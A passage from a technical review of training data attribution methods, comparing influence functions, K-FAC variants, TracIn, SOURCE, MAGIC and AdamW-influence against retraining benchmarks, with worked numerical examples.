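Feldman and Zhang's result suggests a further problem for tracing. If training has moved all the photographs of a class to nearly the same features, the feature similarity in a last-layer score is nearly the same for all of them, and their ranking depends mostly on the size of their training errors. If three photographs of lamps have errors of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02 that all point in the same direction, they will appear in that order for every lamp queried. The list may be a good guide to which photographs are exposed, but it is almost no help in finding which one affected a given prediction. Real rankings will not be quite this uniform, because inverting the curvature can magnify the small differences in features that remain.

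A last-layer score can find exposed examples even though retraining only the last layer made nearly all signs of memorization disappear. This is possible because Feldman and Zhang required a change in accuracy of at least 0.25, whereas a ranking needs only some trace of the difference to remain, such as a slightly higher loss or slightly unusual features.

That trace seems to fade as a network fits its training data more closely. Dorseuil and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 on 100 classes of ImageNet, where some of the models reached 99% accuracy on their training data. They checked how many of the most exposed 1% of examples ranked in the top 5% by each score. About 18% did by the last-layer score and 22% by the plain training loss, though the results varied enough between models to make the difference uncertain. Leverage was almost redundant, because its rank correlation with the loss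 was 0.91, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the close fit to the training data is one reason for the poor result, along with the K-FAC approximation they needed for the larger last layer.

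## Small networks: why influence estimates disagree with retraining

Influence functions often disagree with retraining even when they cover every layer, so a last-layer score may have sources of error besides the layers it leaves out. Most of the evidence about these other sources comes from networks small enough to retrain hundreds or thousands of times.

### Weaker agreement in larger networks

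In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining as networks grew. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and networks so small that they could compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they looked at the most influential sixth of the training flowers. To measure the effect of removing one of these, they continued training from the trained parameters for 7,500 steps without it.

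For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also considerably lower in a network with eight layers. As networks got deeper, the loss curved more sharply around the trained parameters. Basu and colleagues think this makes the influence function's linear extrapolation less accurate. Stronger weight decay reduced the curvature and raised the correlation in a deeper network from 0.47 to 0.72.

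For each image network, they then chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and removed the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, ordered roughly from the smallest to the deepest.

| Network | MNIST digits, highest loss | MNIST digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
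|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The trend is clear, but each number comes from a single test image. In a separate test of the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the image. The networks also differ in more than depth. Weight decay didn't always help: for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it.

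Even where the estimates worked, they worked mainly for the training images with the largest estimated influence. In the small convolutional network, the correlation with retraining was high for the top 100 images but much lower for images around the 30th percentile.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was reliable at this scale. When they trained the original network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

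Basu and colleagues do not mention restricting their analysis to particular layers, so their results appear to describe influence functions for whole networks. This matters when comparing their findings with a later study that disputed them.

### Flaws in the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that influence functions may appear fragile because of how researchers validate them. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attribute the discrepancy with earlier work to its lack of statistical tests.

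Epifano and colleagues computed gradients for only the last layer, and retrained only that layer after removing a flower from the Iris dataset. With the earlier layers frozen, influence functions should work well however many of those layers there are. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether depth harms estimates for a whole network.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they again used last-layer gradients, but they don't mention restricting retraining to the last layer. The correlation fell sharply as the networks grew and was statistically significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. This pattern could come from a mismatch between last-layer estimates and whole-network retraining, or from the problems that Basu and colleagues found. Telling which was responsible would require whole-network estimates for the same models.

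Epifano and colleagues also object to two parts of the standard test, the first of which is the rank correlation. It was about 0.85 both for an Iris network whose estimates matched the measured effects except in scale and for an MNIST network whose estimates were far off. This is a reason to distrust high correlations, but not to dismiss low ones. The objection also matters less to an auditor who needs only the order of the examples.

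Epifano and colleagues also object to retraining from the finished parameters instead of from scratch. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during this retraining, which suggests that the network left the minimum it had settled in, although influence functions assume that it stays nearby. Basu and colleagues had found that the two kinds of retraining gave similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues consider the substitution unproven for large datasets. They acknowledge that they could not establish exactly where the test fails.

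### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, propose that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They split the gap between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Warm start: influence functions describe a small move away from the finished parameters, but retraining from scratch can end up at a different solution.
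- Proximity: damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters, and retraining has no such penalty.
- Non-convergence: if training stopped early, retraining changes the model partly because it continues to learn from the remaining data.
- Linearization: the formula extrapolates in a straight line from slightly reducing an example's weight to removing it.
- Solver error: algorithms for large networks only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

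The earlier one-parameter model, trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, shows how stopping training before convergence can make a correct influence estimate look wrong. Full training would set the parameter to the mean, 3, but suppose training stops at 2. If we then remove the 6 and train to convergence, the parameter stays at 2, the mean of the other three examples, so the removal seems to have no effect. But with both models trained to convergence, removing the 6 lowers the parameter from 3 to 2. The influence formula, applied at the stopping point, correctly predicts this change as (2 − 6)/4 = −1.

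Bae and colleagues therefore define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimize this sum:

average divergence between new and old outputs − (1/N) × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the old parameters

Here N is the number of training examples and λ is the damping constant. The first term discourages changes to the model's outputs on the training data, the second pushes the model to do worse on the removed example, and the third discourages changes to the parameters. The divergence is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent drawn at the old one:

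D(new, old) = L(new) − L(old) − L′(old) × (new − old)

If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. The old parameters therefore minimize the first and third terms even if training stopped early, which removes the non-convergence problem. In the one-parameter model, the divergence is half the squared difference between the new and old parameter. Without damping, the sum is ½(θ − 2)² − ¼ × ½(θ − 6)², which is lowest at θ = 0.67. The PBRF is therefore a change of −1.33, while the influence estimate is −1, and the difference between them is linearization error.

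In general, the influence function with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix gives the initial rate of change of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as a training example's weight falls. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as exact for the PBRF, not as an approximation to ordinary retraining.

To test the idea, Bae and colleagues trained several networks on a tenth of MNIST, then removed 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measured changes in test loss.

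| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 images, any correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so these results give no evidence that the estimates predicted retraining from scratch. The correlations are lower than those Basu and colleagues found, perhaps because Bae and colleagues removed random images rather than those with the largest estimated effects.

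Across their tasks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. Linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Non-convergence was the largest part for a small language model trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap, which is a concern for audits that delete a large block of data.

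The PBRF has since become a common way to interpret influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adopts it for large language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of how groups of examples influence a model, uses the PBRF instead of retraining as the reference for evaluating estimates.

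Agreement with the PBRF shows that an algorithm has calculated what it was designed to calculate. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. Someone who plans to delete the flagged data and train a new model also needs the estimates to agree with retraining. The fully connected network's estimates matched the PBRF almost perfectly, but their correlation with retraining from scratch was 0.01.

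### Noise between training runs

A single retraining from scratch is an unreliable reference because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy".

A method could correctly estimate the effect of removing each example and still show almost no correlation with the results of retraining one model per example, because the loss also varies between training runs. Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing one example raises its average by 0.001. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/n), so reducing it to half the effect, 0.0005, takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. If removing a group of examples raises the average loss by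 0.1, two runs with the group and two without it give the same relative precision.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The LDS tests this only for the mean, by comparing a method's predictions with model outputs averaged over several runs. In their small regression task, removing one training point shifted the model's average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions much more variable. A method that measures only the mean would rank the second point low despite its effect on variability.

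They also show that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. This may be easier than ranking examples, because removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the distribution, so even a method that predicted no change would come close.

Their framework also offers a reason why influence functions can work in networks whose loss has many low points. Unrolling follows the effect of reducing an example's weight through every training step. With the randomness averaged out, each step updates the effect on the parameters as follows:

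new effect = old effect + step size × (gradient/N − Hessian × old effect)

The example's gradient keeps adding to its effect on the parameters, while the curvature shrinks that effect. The effect settles where the two balance, at the inverse Hessian times gradient/N, which is the influence function's estimate of how the parameters move. The derivation doesn't require a unique minimum, but it does assume that the step sizes shrink suitably and that training runs long enough to settle into a local minimum.

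The formula also omits any effect along completely flat directions, and that effect depends on the history of the run. On a dataset of concrete samples, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the omitted effect contributed almost nothing to the predictions. The correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training but was lower earlier, so this result doesn't remove the problem for models whose training stops early.

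Noise can't explain all the errors, because influence functions also score well below 1 on the LDS, which is much less noisy. The quality of the curvature estimate affects that score even when the retrained models stay the same.

### From the Hessian to K-FAC

Practical methods replace the exact Hessian with a simpler approximation. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) measures how much accuracy is lost at each step of simplification, from the exact Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix, then to separate blocks for each layer, then to EK-FAC, and finally to K-FAC.

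**Hessian to Gauss-Newton.** The loss depends on the model's output u, which depends on the parameters. For one parameter and one output, differentiating twice with the chain rule gives two terms:

curvature = L″(u) × (u′)² + L′(u) × u″

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output, and the second from the curvature of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first term, so it treats the network as locally linear. For example, let the output be θ², the target 3 and the loss half the squared error. At θ = 1, the terms are 4 and −4, so the true curvature is 0, but the Gauss-Newton value is 4. At θ = 1.7, where the output is close to the target, the terms are 11.56 and −0.22. The approximation is poor early in training and improves as the model fits its data, because L′(u) approaches zero.

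**Gauss-Newton to blocks.** The next step keeps the curvature within each layer and zeroes the entries that link different layers. Those entries are large when two layers change the output in similar ways. Suppose two layers have one parameter each. Raising the first parameter by 1 raises the output by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 3. With squared error, the Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (4, 6) and (6, 9), and the block version has rows (4, 0) and (0, 9). Raising the first parameter by 3 and lowering the second by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so the full matrix gives zero curvature for this move (36 − 72 + 36). The block version gives 72, as if the data constrained the move, because it ignores how the two layers' effects cancel.

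**Blocks to K-FAC.** Even a single block can be enormous. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC exploits the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input a and the error signal δ that comes back from the layers above. It summarizes the inputs in one matrix and the error signals in another, each with 17 million entries, and uses their Kronecker product, which contains every product of an entry from one with an entry from the other:

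layer's block ≈ average of (a aᵀ) ⊗ average of (δ δᵀ)

K-FAC's approximation would be exact if inputs and error signals were independent. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input a and error signal δ are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²δ², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of δ², which gives 2 × 2 = 4. If δ were instead 0 where a is 2, and 2 where a is 0, the true curvature would be 0, and K-FAC would still give 4.

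K-FAC's two matrices define a set of directions in the layer's parameter space and a curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient along that direction, which gives the correct value in both one-weight examples. It still ignores interactions between the directions, so it can't recover the block's true directions if they differ from K-FAC's. Its accuracy is therefore between that of K-FAC and the exact blocks.

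### What each simplification costs

Hong and colleagues tested all five matrices on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and used 1,617 of them for training. The networks were small and fully connected. To compute the LDS for each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each, about 5,000 in total. They also measured the curvature error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which would return the original gradient if the inverse were perfect.

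More accurate curvature estimates consistently gave better attribution. The exact Hessian performed about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or better, followed by the separate blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Increasing depth from one layer to four and then eight lowered the LDS and raised the curvature error for every method. The links between layers also became much stronger, and K-FAC's directions matched those of the exact blocks less well. This test is far less noisy than removing single training examples, and its results support part of Basu and colleagues' original claim, though only for one small dataset.

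The table shows each step's share of the total curvature error and of the total drop in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, in a network with eight layers of 16 units. A negative share means the LDS rose slightly at that step.

| Step | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
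| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 1,000 epochs, dropping the links between layers accounted for about 8% of the curvature error but 47% of the LDS loss. Going from separate blocks to EK-FAC accounted for half of the curvature error but less than a tenth of the LDS loss. The overall size of a curvature error is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms attribution. After 10 epochs, the step to the Gauss-Newton matrix harmed attribution most, as expected while the model still fits its data badly.

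The LDS figures add up to 100% because they are shares of the total loss, although *Better Hessians Matter* once calls them percentage points. The distinction matters at 1,000 epochs, when the methods' scores were close together, so the 47% is a large share of a fairly small loss.

The shares also vary erratically between networks. In networks with a single hidden layer, after 100 epochs, the cross-layer step accounted for 9% of the LDS loss with 16 units, 47% with 32, 25% with 64 and 43% with 128. Hong and colleagues discarded all directions with curvature below a fixed threshold and did not test other thresholds. The choice of threshold could matter because low-curvature directions contribute substantially to good estimates.

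### Why this matters for a single layer

A last-layer influence function inverts only the last layer's block of the curvature matrix, without the Schur complement correction, so it ignores the same links between layers that Hong and colleagues removed. The digits experiment suggests that these links can affect rankings even when they make up a small part of the curvature.

The 47% is neither an estimate of how much a last-layer score loses nor a lower limit on that loss. When Hong and colleagues removed the links, they kept the gradients and curvature of every layer, so an example could still score highly because of its effect on an early layer. A last-layer score discards the contributions of earlier layers as well as the links, and the two omissions could add to each other or partly cancel.

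There is also a theoretical reason to expect weaker links between layers in language models. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that, at random initialization, the links become negligible relative to the blocks as the number of output classes grows. A language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, while the digits task has ten classes. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, and in the digits experiment the links grew much stronger with depth. It is an open question whether a large vocabulary weakens the links more than dozens of layers strengthen them.

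### ASTRA: better curvature without the full matrix

ASTRA, the method behind Wang and colleagues' LDS of around 0.5, avoids most of these simplifications. It builds on an older approach, used in the LiSSA algorithm, that starts with a guess at the inverse-curvature product and repeatedly corrects it. Each correction needs only the product of the curvature matrix and the current guess, which software can compute without storing the full matrix.

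The older approach is slow in directions with low curvature. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − (step size × curvature), and the largest curvature limits the step size. If the largest curvature is 1 and the step size is 0.5, then in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, about 90% of the error remains after 200 steps. Stopping there has almost the same effect as adding 0.01 to the damping, which is ten times the curvature in that direction.

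ASTRA divides each correction by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. If this estimate is 0.002, twice the true value, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 0.001/0.002 = 0.75, and 0.3% of the error is left after 20 steps. EK-FAC's inaccuracies affect how quickly the calculation converges but not the final answer, which uses the full damped Gauss-Newton matrix, including the links between layers.

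ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the older approach can need thousands. Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on tabular data, small image sets and a fine-tuned language model, and it scored higher than EK-FAC on the LDS in almost every case. The largest improvement was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA scored 0.6 when its estimates were averaged over several trained networks. The gap is probably this large because K-FAC and EK-FAC need extra assumptions for convolutional layers.

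Two differences may explain why these gains seem to conflict with Bae and colleagues' finding that solver error is small. Bae and colleagues measured how far the error moved the network's outputs on average, and the digits experiment shows that a small numerical error can do much more damage to a ranking. They also used LiSSA, which doesn't make EK-FAC's assumptions.

Averaging over separately trained networks helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that once the curvature is accurate, more of the remaining error comes from assuming a single best solution, and averaging can reduce that error. For models that have not converged, they applied ASTRA to SOURCE, an approximate form of unrolling. SOURCE divides the training run into segments and needs an inverse-curvature product for each.

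ASTRA has to repeat its calculation for every query, though a few hundred steps take much less compute than finding a gradient for every training example. Its results also don't show how much of the improvement came from restoring the links between layers, because it corrects EK-FAC's errors within each layer too.

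## Fine-tuned language models: tracing gradients against repeated training runs

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model on a smaller dataset, can take so few steps that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. They can also record which examples the model saw at each step and how much the parameters changed. Some attribution methods use only the final fine-tuned model, while others use part or all of this record.

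### TracIn: adding up the steps

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit each training example with the changes in the query's loss that occur when the model trains on it. A step of gradient descent on one example changes the parameters by minus the step size times the training gradient. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is roughly the query gradient times the change in the parameters, so:

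fall in query loss ≈ step size × (query gradient · training gradient)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also lowers the loss on the query. TracIn adds up this effect over every step that used the example. When a step uses a batch, TracIn credits each example with the effect of its own gradient, divided by the batch size.

If the one-parameter model with training examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 and query 5 starts at 0, the gradients are −6 for the example 6 and −5 for the query. For a step of size 0.1 on that example, the predicted fall in the query's loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3. The step moves the parameter to 0.6, and the loss actually falls by 2.82, from 12.5 to 9.68. In a small network trained on MNIST digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes over single steps was 0.978.

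Computing gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of step size × (query gradient · training gradient)

Tracing gradients through selected checkpoints treats each example as if the model had trained on it once between one checkpoint and the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

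The shortcut that takes the least compute uses only the final checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to a plain gradient product. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, where the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. Different checkpoints also carry different information. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there.

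In the one-parameter model, training ends at 3, where the gradient for the example 3 is zero, so that example's final-checkpoint score is zero for every query. At the start of training, a step of size 0.1 on it lowers the loss on the query 5 by about 1.5, so its full TracIn score is positive. Removing the 3 leaves 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is also 3, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. TracIn measures how the loss fell during training, which can differ from the effect of removing the example. Garima and colleagues defend this choice by noting that deleting one of several duplicates may change nothing, even though the copies together had a large effect.

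Garima and colleagues used the last-layer shortcut when they introduced TracIn. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then applied TracIn to the last layer only. They ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, and the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions and representer points found less than half. Those two methods also used only the last layer, so the comparison can't show what the earlier layers would have added.

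### Following the effect to the end of the run

Later training steps partly undo the effect of an earlier one, which TracIn ignores. In the one-parameter model with steps of size 0.1, each later step shrinks a displacement to 90% of its size. The step on the 6 moved the parameter by 0.6, but after 20 more steps only 0.07 of that remains. Unrolling takes this into account. For plain gradient descent, removing an example from one step has this estimated effect:

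rise in query loss ≈ step size × final query gradient · (I − step size × Hessian) … (I − step size × Hessian) × training gradient

Here I is the identity matrix, and each later step has its own bracket, which contains the Hessian at that step. Calculating this exactly requires the model's state at every step of the run.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid storing all those states. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as if they did not change systematically within each one. Wang and colleagues note that it also treats the two as independent of each other. The steps within a segment then form a geometric series with a simple sum. For K steps of size η in a direction with curvature h, the example's gradient is multiplied by:

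(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

An influence function multiplies it by 1/h instead, and TracIn multiplies it by the total step size, ηK. The table compares the three for 100 steps of size 0.1.

| Curvature | TracIn | Influence function | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.95 |

SOURCE agrees with the influence function in directions where training has had time to converge, and with TracIn in directions where training has barely begun to converge. The influence function assumes that training has converged in every direction, so it greatly overstates a training example's effect in flat directions.

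Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. SOURCE also works for models trained on one dataset and then another. An influence function for the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, which is false if the model has partly forgotten the first.

MAGIC differentiates through the training run to compute the exact rate at which the query's loss changes as each example's weight changes. It starts with the query gradient at the finished model and works backwards one step at a time. At each step, it reloads the parameters, optimizer state and batch, then calculates how the query's loss depends on the weight of each example in that batch and on the model's state before the step. It carries the second result back to the previous step, and adds up each example's contributions over the whole run.

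One such calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for one query. Ilyas and Engstrom report in *MAGIC* that each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues aim to recover the results for many queries at once from compressed measurements.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it still predicts the effect of removing training examples by extrapolating linearly from a tiny change in their weights. On Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 when Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data. The score fell across their tasks as they removed more, up to 20%.

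MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative jump. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then assigns no score to the data used in those steps.

### When the formula assumes the wrong optimizer

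TracIn's derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and so does the unrolling formula above. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls TracIn's ideal case, plain gradient descent on one example at a time, unrealistic in practice. Most language models train with AdamW, which keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and another, v, of its squared gradient. Each step is then:

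new parameters = (1 − η × weight decay) × old parameters − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (0, 0.2). The dot products with the query's gradient are 4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A ranks first. If √v is (8, 0.1), AdamW's division changes A's contribution to 4/8 = 0.5 and B's to 0.2/0.1 = 2, so B ranks first.

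Garima and colleagues expected the checkpoint version of TracIn to keep the same form under other optimizers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that ignoring the optimizer makes unrolling considerably less accurate. Their method, AdamW-influence, tracks how removing an example changes the parameters and AdamW's two running averages, m and v. Both averages change at the step where the example is missing. At every later step, the altered parameters produce a different batch gradient, which changes the averages again. Tracking all three quantities takes about three times as much working memory and compute as SGD-influence, the version for plain gradient descent.

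To test both versions, Deng and colleagues removed an example from one training update, continued the run as before, and measured the change in loss. In a run with several passes through the data, this is a smaller intervention than deleting the example altogether. The table gives the rank correlations between each version's estimates and the measured effects of 50 randomly chosen removals. GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia text, and Llama 3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on instructions.

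| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer raised every correlation by at least 74% but left a large error at the higher learning rates. In further tests on MNIST, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error to linear extrapolation. Each step adds some error, larger steps add more, and the errors accumulate over training. Rounding and small irregularities in GPU calculations, the third source they considered, mattered little.

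As a result, the scores were most reliable for examples used near the end of a run. AdamW-influence ranked those examples almost perfectly within a batch at all three learning rates tested. Someone auditing a long run should therefore trust the scores of early examples less. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so they could help identify the scores that need checking.

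### What each method needs

TrackStar works from a single checkpoint and suits very large datasets. It divides each gradient by the square root of the optimizer's average squared gradient and compresses the result by random projection. It then corrects for curvature, using a matrix estimated from both training and query gradients, and scales every gradient to length one. The score is the dot product of the training example's processed gradient and the query's. Chang and colleagues store the compressed training gradients, so they can compare a new query with every stored example without first narrowing the list by keyword search. They applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 365 million passages.

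All the methods in the table also need the training examples themselves.

| Method | Model states | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Final-checkpoint gradient product, EK-FAC | Final model | None |
| TrackStar | Final model | Optimizer's average squared gradients |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Learning rates |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | Learning rates and the number of steps in each segment |
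| AdamW-influence | The recorded run | Example gradients, both optimizer averages, learning rates and batches at every step |
| MAGIC | A run that one can replay exactly | Starting parameters, optimizer states and the order of the batches |

Quirke and colleagues point out that the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint. Outside auditors can therefore use SOURCE and MAGIC only on fine-tuning that they run themselves.

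### Bergson: 400 retrained models

Quirke and colleagues compared four of these methods in Bergson, their open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText with almost the same settings as Ilyas and Engstrom, who trained for four epochs on 4,608 passages of 512 tokens each. At Bergson's batch size of 64 passages, that is 288 updates. Quirke and colleagues then retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data and calculated the LDS for 50 queries.

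| Method | LDS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ± 0.015 |

Methods that followed the training run more closely did better, and Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to exact unrolling that the budget allows. They attribute TrackStar's low score to compression. Scaling gradients to length one may also contribute, because the length of an example's gradient helps determine how far removing the example would move the model.

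MAGIC's lead is partly due to how Ilyas and Engstrom set up the test. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so the task is to predict how one particular run would have changed. An example may matter more in that run because it came up when the learning rate was at its peak. EK-FAC doesn't account for when the model saw an example, so it can't predict such differences.

An auditor who wants to know why a specific model misbehaves needs attributions for the training run that produced it, while someone choosing data for the next model needs the average over many possible runs. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would also estimate this average, using several times the compute.

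MAGIC can work on larger models if the fine-tuning is light. Quirke and colleagues used it for their biosecurity test on a 7-billion-parameter model. They combined the test questions into one query to avoid a separate calculation for each, and trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to the frozen original model. Scoring only the adapters therefore covers every trained weight, as a last-layer score does when the other layers are frozen.

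### Single removals in very short runs

EK-FAC did much better in a test by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *dattri-LLM*, another attribution library. They trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 short Wikipedia passages, each in a single pass of 16 updates. They then replayed the run 50 times, each time leaving one randomly chosen passage out of its batch, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages.

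The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes. Dashes mark methods that exceeded the memory or disk limits, including the limit of a single GPU.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 81,920 weights per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 5,120 weights per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
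| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

EK-FAC reached a correlation of 0.664 on GPT-2, compared with 0.257 in Bergson. Correlations were near zero when researchers removed single images and retrained small networks from scratch. Several features of the GPT-2 test help explain the difference.

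The runs differed only in the missing passage, so random variation between them could not obscure its effect. Liu and colleagues also used 32-bit arithmetic and disabled dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. These controls make it possible to measure the effect of removing a single passage. They probably don't explain the difference from Bergson, though, because MAGIC could hardly have scored 0.983 there if the runs had varied at random.

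The runs were also very short. Sixteen updates with a peak learning rate of 0.00001 barely change the model, so its final gradients are close to the gradients when it saw each passage. Bergson's runs had 288 updates, and the peak learning rate in Ilyas and Engstrom's settings was 80 times as high. Deng and colleagues tested only unrolling methods, but also found that estimates improved with lower learning rates and fewer remaining steps.

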